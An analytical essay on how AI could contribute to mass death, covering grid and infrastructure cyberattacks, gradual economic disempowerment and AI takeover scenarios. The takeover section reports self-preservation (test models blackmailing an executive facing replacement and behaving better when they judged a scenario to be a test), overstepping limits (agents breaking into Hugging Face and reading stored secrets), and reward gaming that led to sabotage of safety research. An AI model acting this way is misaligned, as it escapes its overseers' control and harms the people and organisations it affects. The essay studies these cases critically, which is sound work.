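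An AI system could also cause an outage by accident. Ordinary software did this in 2003, when a bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators didn't realise that their power lines were failing, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. An AI system that forecasts demand or recommends which lines to switch off could mislead operators in a similar way, and one with direct control could act on its own mistake. Unlike an attack, an error can't be timed to do the most harm. But errors are more likely in conditions that the system has rarely met, such as record cold, and blackouts also kill the most people in those conditions.

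Errors and attacks both become more dangerous when many services depend on the same product. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. If 100 water companies use different systems, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, about one fails each year and the others can send help. If they all use one AI model with a 1% chance each year of a fatal flaw, the average is still one failure a year. But there would be many years with no failures, which would make the model look very safe, and then one in which all 100 companies fail together.

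The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is a mild example of this. It reached less than 1% of Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals that had good reasons to buy the same product.

### What AI can do for attackers and defenders

AI systems can now find serious flaws in widely used software, and write the code to exploit them, with little human help. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model did both without human direction across a very wide range of software. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It said only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. AI systems have also carried out attacks unprompted.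 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

Official warnings have become more urgent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar message. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the expected targets. Many of these companies sell security products or AI models, so they have more of a commercial reason to stress the danger than the intelligence agencies do.

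People who would use these abilities already exist. In August 2026, the American government disrupted hacking platforms run by QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group that sold its services to the Chinese government and others. *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers had used QTFY's tools against military targets and critical infrastructure. In 2024, American agencies said another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for a possible conflict.

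However, an attacker needs more than a software flaw to cause a blackout. They have to get into a company's office network and then reach the separate computers that control pumps or breakers. They must also get past safety devices, many of them mechanical, and then stop the staff from restoring service. AI is best at the steps that involve reading and writing code, and has less of an advantage where success depends on how particular equipment, such as a valve, behaves.

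### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The most serious recent test of these fears began in August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in the core of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The flaw had been there for more than a decade, according to Jacobson's *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (2026). An attacker who exploited it could run commands on the computer hosting a website and take control of the site. The emergency, which soon involved two critical flaws, became known as PHP2Shell, after the "shell" through which people give a computer commands.

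Calif told PHP's maintainers privately so they could prepare a fix, but word leaked before they released it on 21 October. Amazon said attackers had begun probing four days before the flaws became public. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). Much of the early disruption came from precautions, as governments and companies took websites offline while they installed the fix, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services.

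SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation of the flaws as of 26 October, although one group of decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract hackers, received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, though these were configured to make attacks easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement connecting a breach at a European government agency to the flaws.

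The security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The company Dream described a separate campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls (devices that filter traffic into a network) visible on the internet, narrowed these to 240 targets in four countries and broke into 24. On 22 of them they did little more than leave a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the American government, and one of those crashed and never came back online. Dream also found traces of AI tools, including Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi.

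Exploiting the flaws was harder than many people had feared, because an attack usually had to suit the particular system, though that may not last. The security company Trail of Bits built an attack that its chief executive said worked reliably on standard servers, but it didn't release the code. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, AI gave defenders about two months to prepare. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. It's hard to tell, because a threat that was stopped by a successful emergency response can look exaggerated afterwards.

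The emergency posed little direct threat to essential services, since a hospital can treat patients without its website. But the security executive John Gallagher told Greig that attackers could use the same search methods to find other devices exposed to the internet, including some that control physical equipment. Many of these devices are too old to receive repairs, so their owners would have to replace them.

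### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already told the American government, and they plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

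Essential services rely on cryptography to check that an instruction or update really comes from its supplier. Someone who could forge that proof might send malicious software to thousands of companies at once, much as CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update. The OpenAI and Anthropic announcement isn't evidence that anyone can do this, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads it as a strong sign that no cryptographic "apocalypse" is imminent. The greater risk is probably that essential services are slow to replace old equipment. A water company may keep the same controllers for 20 years, while a technology company can update its servers in months.

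### Why a long blackout would be hard to cause

Control systems differ in equipment, wiring and software from site to site, so an attack designed for one power station may do nothing at another. This helps explain why Russia, which has some of the world's best hackers, has done far more damage to Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones than with code. But many sites also share some technology. In January 2024 malicious software that used Modbus, a common language for industrial equipment around the world, was used to attack a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. The attack left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. AI also makes it easier to tailor an attack to each site, so the protection these differences provide will probably weaken.

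Workers can often run services by hand. Ukrainian crews ended the 2015 blackout by driving to substations and closing the breakers manually, and hospitals can go back to paper records. But manual operation is slower and needs people who know how to do it. A company that uses AI to cut its control-room staff may save money for years, then find that nobody remembers how to run the plant without AI.

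The hardest objection to judge is that defenders have the same AI. Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and the PHP flaws are a good example of them finding problems first. But once a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed on every device. If a million devices share a flaw and their owners fix 99% of them, 10,000 remain vulnerable, and AI helps an attacker find those. Defenders seem likely to do best with modern software that updates itself, and worst at small hospitals and water companies with old equipment and few security staff.

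An attack during a war would be much more dangerous than one in peacetime. The attacker could time it for a cold spell, bomb the repair crews and strike again whenever the power came back. Thousands of deaths would then be quite plausible, since Texas suffered hundreds and Puerto Rico thousands without any attack. A million deaths would probably require an outage lasting months across a large country, with little outside help.

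Many of the best defences against outages work whatever the cause. Spare transformers, fuel for hospital generators, regular practice at running equipment by hand and a list of people who rely on electric breathing equipment would save lives in a storm as well as in a cyberattack. Companies can also keep a second control system from a different supplier, so that one bad update can't disable both.

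## Mass death that nobody intends: social breakdown and an economy that no longer needs people

The harm a blackout does depends partly on the society it hits. A country with savings, trusted officials and helpful neighbours can get through an outage that would kill many people in a country already struggling with mass unemployment and riots. AI could therefore contribute to mass deaths that nobody intends by weakening a society's ability to cope with a disaster that AI didn't cause. Such deaths could also occur without any sudden disaster, if AI led companies and governments to gradually stop needing people and then stop providing for them.

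### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. The usual story of an AI disaster is decisive, meaning that one sudden event, typically caused by a superintelligence, ends humanity or ruins its future. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms interact and weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little damage by itself.

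Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Governments have failed to provide an adequate universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), partly because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it almost impossible for people to agree on facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and false stories already circulating make it harder to restore order. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

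Earlier damage can make a shock worse by slowing the recovery. Suppose an attack stops 30% of a country's food deliveries, and the country can normally restore half of those still missing each week. After four weeks, less than 2% of all deliveries are still missing. If strikes, distrust and broken payment systems cut the rate of repair to 10% a week, about 20% are still missing after four weeks, and many people are hungry.

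But Kasirzadeh gives no death toll and doesn't explain how most of the victims would die. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates scenarios of this kind as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because they have no obvious path to an existential catastrophe. In one of Martin's stories, a computer virus cuts tens of millions of people off from their money and essential services, causing panic and economic collapse, but a slow recovery follows. Martin acknowledges that the ratings come from intuition, but the scenarios do lack an obvious path to existential catastrophe.

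Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic also supports the objection. It disrupted nearly every country at once, yet food supplies mostly held and the world economy was back to its pre-pandemic size in 2021.

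In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accumulative stories include only feedback that makes things worse. The people in them move towards disaster without organising, striking or voting for someone who promises to stop it. Real people would notice and react, which could stop the decline. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by this, because the reaction could itself be violent, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

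### How chaos kills

Social breakdown kills mainly by keeping people from food, clean water and medical care for months at a time. Violence usually kills fewer people directly than the hunger and disease that follow when farmers flee and clinics close. Historical death tolls are very uncertain, partly because collapsing states stop counting the dead.

| Event | Estimated deaths | How most people died |
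|---|---|---|
| Taiping civil war, China, 1850–64 | 20 to 30 million | Famine and disease, as well as massacres |
| Bengal famine, 1943 | 2 to 3 million | Hunger and disease after food prices outran wages |
| Great Leap Forward famine, China, 1959–61 | 15 to 45 million | Hunger after the state took too much grain |
| Somalia, 1991–92 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Hunger and disease after the government fell |
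| Russia, 1992–2001 | 2.5 to 3 million early adult deaths | Heart disease, alcohol, accidents and violence |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1998–2007 | Up to 5.4 million | Mostly disease and malnutrition |

The Congolese figure comes from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, which attributed fewer than one death in ten to violence. Critics think it assumed too low a peacetime death rate and so blamed the war for too many deaths. One group of demographers estimated only about 200,000 excess deaths up to 2004. Even using the higher figure, about 6% of humanity would die in five years if the whole world lost people at the same rate. That is well short of a global catastrophe, though the Congo received foreign aid that would not exist if every country collapsed together.

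A sudden loss of income can cause a famine even when food is available. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below its recent average and higher than in 1941, a year without famine. Wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers and fishermen could pay. Later historians have argued that the harvest was worse than Sen's data suggested, but most agree that the people who starved were those too poor to buy food. If AI destroyed people's earnings and nothing replaced them, famine could occur even in a country with plenty of food.

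Panic can also make food scarce. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Something similar happened to rice in 2008. The world harvest was good, but a few governments restricted exports, others hurried to buy, and the price roughly tripled within months. It fell once Japan signalled that it might release its stocks. Convincing false reports of a crop failure could start such a panic, and automated trading could speed it up. The world stores enough grain for three or four months, though more than half of it is in China.

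False information played a large part in the deadliest famine on record. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, so the state took grain that villages needed to survive. In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station urged listeners to kill Tutsi. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that its broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the genocide, although other researchers think the station mattered less. In both countries, a powerful organisation acted on the lies or used them to direct killers. Without such an organisation, false information has killed far fewer people. Rumours on WhatsApp about child kidnappers led mobs in India to kill a few dozen people in 2017 and 2018.

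The Great Leap Forward also shows that mass death doesn't require the breakdown of order. Mao's government was firmly in control, and it prevented villagers from hiding grain, leaving or publicly contradicting the harvest reports.

### Shocks that societies survived

Mass unemployment doesn't reliably raise the death rate. During the Great Depression, US unemployment passed 20% and suicides increased. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found that life expectancy still rose, from about 57 years in 1929 to about 63 in 1932, because deaths from most other causes fell.

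Russia had the opposite experience after the Soviet Union collapsed. Factories stopped paying wages, savings became worthless and the health system decayed. The 2.5 to 3 million early deaths amounted to about 2% of the population over a decade. Economists disagree about how many resulted from the economic collapse and how many from cheap alcohol, which became easier to get after the government abandoned its campaign against drinking. Russia is still the best evidence that an economic shock can kill millions of people without a famine or a major war.

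A government that acts quickly can keep people who lose their jobs out of poverty. American unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April 2020, but the Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty fell that year because Congress sent money to nearly every household. At the time, the government could borrow cheaply, and most people expected most of the jobs to return. Supporting people whose jobs were gone for good would require permanent taxes, probably on the companies that replaced those workers.

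Sen also observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Journalists report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it lose elections. The pattern is strong, though critics point to smaller food crises in democracies, such as Niger's in 2005. It suggests that false information could do the most harm if voters couldn't tell real reports of hunger from fake ones, because the pressure that normally makes governments act could then fail.

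Social breakdown that AI contributes to could therefore plausibly kill thousands of people, or millions in a poor country with a weak government. Killing a tenth of humanity would require food systems to fail on several continents for a year or more. A shock large enough to cause that, such as a nuclear war, would itself cause most of the deaths.

### Why governments look after people

In the slower scenario, governments and companies lose their reasons for treating people well. Governments need workers who pay taxes, soldiers who fight and citizens who obey the law without constant force. Companies need staff and customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these needs one at a time, without any system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

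Jedlička summarises how this would happen in three areas. AI replaces people in jobs and then in economic decisions, so people no longer have much effect on the economy. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, which changes what people value. Officials hand over more of governing to AI, until the state runs efficiently but voters have little effect on it. Each change makes the others easier. For example, people without jobs can't strike, so they have less political influence, and rules that protect them become easier to drop.

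David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a more personal version of the argument in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published in January 2026. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger economies and armies.

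In Duvenaud's account, unemployed citizens would become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger basic income would be their only way to get richer. Governments could find this intolerable and restrict protest. They would also no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. A country that kept its freedoms might fall behind one that didn't.

States that live off oil offer a rough test, because they too can collect revenue without taxing much labour. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, makes this comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and pay for health care and schools. Their citizens live comfortably, though they have little political power. Equatorial Guinea fits the argument better, since its rulers became very rich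 from oil while much of the population stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited greatly. Institutions that exist before the wealth arrives seem to matter a lot, which is a reason to settle how to share the gains from AI before most people lose their jobs.

Being needed has also often failed to protect people. Slave owners needed their slaves, and Mao needed the peasants who starved. Protection often came instead from the ability to refuse, leave, vote or fight back. AI could also weaken some of these protections, particularly the ability to strike, but it wouldn't automatically take away the vote.

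### When farmland goes to machines

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while people stayed alive and even prospered. Mass death would require a further step, which Chin describes as people losing their paid work and becoming unable to afford what they need to survive.

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story that ends in human extinction. Language models take over business correspondence, and then humanoid robots become common. Because the robots are good company and argue for their own rights, some countries recognise them as legal persons. From 2030 they join the workforce and soon do nearly every job better than people. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, and some countries later let the systems hold office themselves. This works well at first, and many people benefit.

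But robots eventually become the main producers, consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines pays better than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines also rises. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

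Critch and Tsimerman class this as unintentional because nobody sets out to kill humanity, although the killing of protesters is deliberate. People starve much as they did in Bengal, except that in this scenario the food really does disappear. Another parallel is the Irish famine, which began in 1845 when disease destroyed the potato crop and killed about a million people, or one in eight. Irish farms kept exporting grain and cattle to buyers in Britain because the starving could not afford them.

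In an even closer parallel, Scottish landlords evicted tenants from the Highlands to make room for sheep, which were more profitable. The evictions caused great suffering but relatively few deaths, partly because the tenants could find work in cities or abroad. In an economy run by machines, displaced people would have nowhere to go where their labour was needed.

This scenario also requires machines to use an enormous amount of land. A solar farm produces very roughly a million kilowatt-hours per hectare per year, so panels covering about 2% of the world's cropland could generate as much electricity as the whole world uses now. Covering all of it would make sense only if electricity demand grew about fiftyfold, and deserts would usually be a better place to start. That growth would take about 28 years if demand doubled every five years, and less than six if it doubled every year.

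Duvenaud expects a similar order of events. Goods and services would first become much cheaper, and people might live in luxury for a long time. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or energy became scarce again. Using an acre of land for one family might then look like a selfish waste of resources that could support millions of digital minds.

### Owners, voters and taxes

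Feeding everyone would be cheap for such an economy. UN agencies put the average cost of a healthy diet in 2024 at about $4.50 a day, after adjusting for price differences between countries. At that price, feeding the world costs about $13 trillion a year, or 7% of world output. If output grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.7%. Competition for land could raise food prices, but they would have to rise tenfold to bring the share back to 7%.

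People would also still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough but detailed notes, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own the machines. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily and give people the money. Competition doesn't push owners to give property to their machines, since an owner can have an AI system invest for them. These points are a serious problem for Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which people lose out largely because robots gain the right to earn money and vote.

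According to the same notes, most people could lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials, but it is about ten times less likely that every human loses power while AI systems remain well aligned, because the leaders of a few governments and companies could see the problem coming and cooperate. A slow change would also leave time to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that governments could focus redistribution on those who lose their jobs.

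Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a person who lives on dividends or a basic income has no other support if those payments stop. Duvenaud compares future owners to British kings, who once had real power and now have mostly ceremonial duties, and to the English aristocracy, which owned the land but missed out on most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

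These examples are much stronger evidence that people could lose power than that they could lose their lives. Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war against Parliament, not after fading into irrelevance. The aristocrats ended up only slightly poorer, by Duvenaud's account, and the royal family still lives in palaces. Duvenaud acknowledges having no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever, and agrees that keeping them alive could be very cheap.

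In the most plausible deadly version of this scenario, a few people keep control and neglect everyone else. The Irish famine shows that a rich state can let people with little political weight starve even when it can afford to help them. But such neglect would have to continue for years in many countries at once to kill a tenth of humanity, and it would cause extinction only if the people in control starved too. They would also need either enough armed force to suppress billions of hungry people or enough propaganda to keep them quiet.

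### Early signs in 2025 and 2026

The effect of AI on work is the most carefully measured part of these scenarios. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces people's work rather than helping them do it, and pay changed much less than employment.

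Later studies disagree about how visible the damage is.

| Study | Group | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | 16% relative fall in employment |
| Fairlie and Wu, September 2026 | Recent American graduates | No jump in unemployment in summer 2026 |
| Kaymak, November 2026 | Workers in exposed occupations | Larger rise in unemployment since late 2022, especially for the young |

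In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points but still showed no significant increase in 2026. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. Workers in occupations exposed to AI are not losing their jobs faster than before, but those without a job are taking longer to find one. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

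This is decent evidence that AI is already making it harder for some young people to start a career. The effect is far smaller than the loss of 40% of jobs in Kasirzadeh's story, and none of these studies connects AI to hunger or unrest.

Researchers have also shown that AI can change people's political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But a change of opinion after one conversation is weak evidence about whether false information can break up a society, and nobody has measured how much of any decline in public trust is due to AI.

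There is even less evidence on whether governments are starting to need their citizens less. A useful measure would be the share of public revenue that comes from work. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions, which people pay mostly out of wages, bring in about half of tax revenue. Nobody has yet shown that AI has lowered that share, or that any government has cut support for its people because machines can do their work.

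## An AI system that takes control and kills

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. A takeover requires at least one system to work against people, whereas people could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. This scenario depends on AI more than any other, because the system would choose how to kill people and resist attempts to stop it.

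The argument that this could happen has six premises:

1. Companies build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems have aims that nobody intended.
3. Their developers fail to notice this or to correct it.
4. The systems gain resources and allies.
5. People can't stop them.
6. The systems have a reason to kill.

The second premise comes from how companies train AI systems. Developers reward outputs that score well because they can't write a modern system's aims directly into its code. The system therefore acquires whatever tendencies earned high scores. If the people or programs scoring the outputs can't tell an honest report from a convincing false one, training rewards both equally.

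The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories. This reasoning applies to a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of a stable goal, but it doesn't show that training produces such systems.

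### Two versions of the story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a takeover. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, and is making a year's progress every week. Agent-4 has learned to succeed at tasks and appear honest, and it secretly sabotages research that might expose it. The safety team finds signs of this, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

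Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 wins officials over with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. The American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other, let their AI systems run weapons programmes and factories. The two countries' AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a single system that serves the interests of both AIs. In mid-2030, when people get in the way of its expansion, this system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts the survivors with drones. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee votes to slow down and humans stay in control.

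In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue more generally that because developers grow AI systems rather than design them, a superintelligence would end up wanting strange things that have little to do with human welfare. They illustrate this with a story about a system called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, collects money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves people dependent on it for treatment. Sable becomes superintelligent only later, and everyone dies as its industry consumes the planet.

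| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Superintelligence in December 2027, mass killing in mid-2030 | No dates |
| Means | Official trust, then robots, biological weapons and drones | Money, human helpers and disease in the story, but possibly methods nobody can foresee |
| Motive | People are in the way of expansion | People use resources and might build a rival AI |
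| Chance to stop it | Good until late 2027 | Almost none once anyone builds a superintelligence |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow their story. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose without knowing which moves your opponent will make. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A strong player can beat even an excellent chess program that starts without its queen. An AI system would start with no factories, army or legal rights, so the outcome depends on both how clever it is and what people give it.

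The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates several times. When the scenario came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, though their median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

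The largest change came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date in their book, so they have no comparable forecast to revise.

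The AI Futures Project also changed the plot in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, which is closer to the real industry. Close competition makes it harder for any company to pause, but also harder for one AI system to take over unopposed.

### How fast AI research is accelerating

The evidence for the first premise, that companies will build systems far more capable than people, became much stronger in late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They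 calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so a year's progress takes about seven months. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. As recently as August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Such a surprising result suggests the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to check the estimate.

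Faster research doesn't guarantee superintelligence either. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million human researchers, yet progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, because OpenBrain runs short of computing power for experiments. Real companies could hit such limits earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

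### Unintended aims in the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly found AI models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. In a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, models acting as an email assistant at a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs. In a more contrived test, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

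The researchers had designed these situations to leave the models few good options, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was probably a test. This suggests that tests could make some models look safer than they are.

Other experiments show how ordinary training could produce bad aims by accident. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage their safety research in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely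 prevented the cheating from leading to sabotage.

So training can produce aims that nobody wanted, and those aims can spread from one kind of task to another. But none of these experiments found a model with a lasting plan to gain power, which the takeover argument depends on. The success against sabotage is also a reason for hope, although the same method may not work on much more capable models.

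### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own investigation. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account on another service. Meanwhile, they broke into OpenAI's internal systems, read 956 stored secrets, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud.

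OpenAI had several chances to stop this. About a month before the first alarm, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board. The alarm came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI's failure was mainly in how it responded to the warnings. Something similar happens in *AI 2027*, where the safety team finds the warning signs and the committee decides to carry on.

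OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. When it investigated, it also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one case, an agent was rewarded for solving a task after copying the answer. This is good evidence that the mechanism behind the second premise operates in real AI development.

The breach fell far short of a takeover. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake or meant to hurt anyone, and investigators could work out what they had done. However, the agents acquired passwords, administrator rights and access to other organisations' computers, all of which a takeover would require. They did so to achieve a much more modest goal, as Omohundro predicted.

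Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said their models hacked real systems during tests. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy, including a case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". An agent may remove a rule like this simply because it gets in the way of a task, so the removal is not necessarily a rebellion.

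In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. By then the total had reached 19. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company rated two of the four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. That delay is better evidence for the third premise than the Hugging Face breach, because an AI company can't correct behaviour it hasn't noticed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly, though that figure doesn't show how many were dangerous.

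### From computers to factories

To control a country, an AI system would need access to computers, money, people willing to work for it, and eventually machines that could replace those workers. It might steal or earn the money, and it could hire people online who didn't know who their employer was. In *AI 2027*, the AI system needs to do little of this secretly, because governments and companies give it power in return for useful work.

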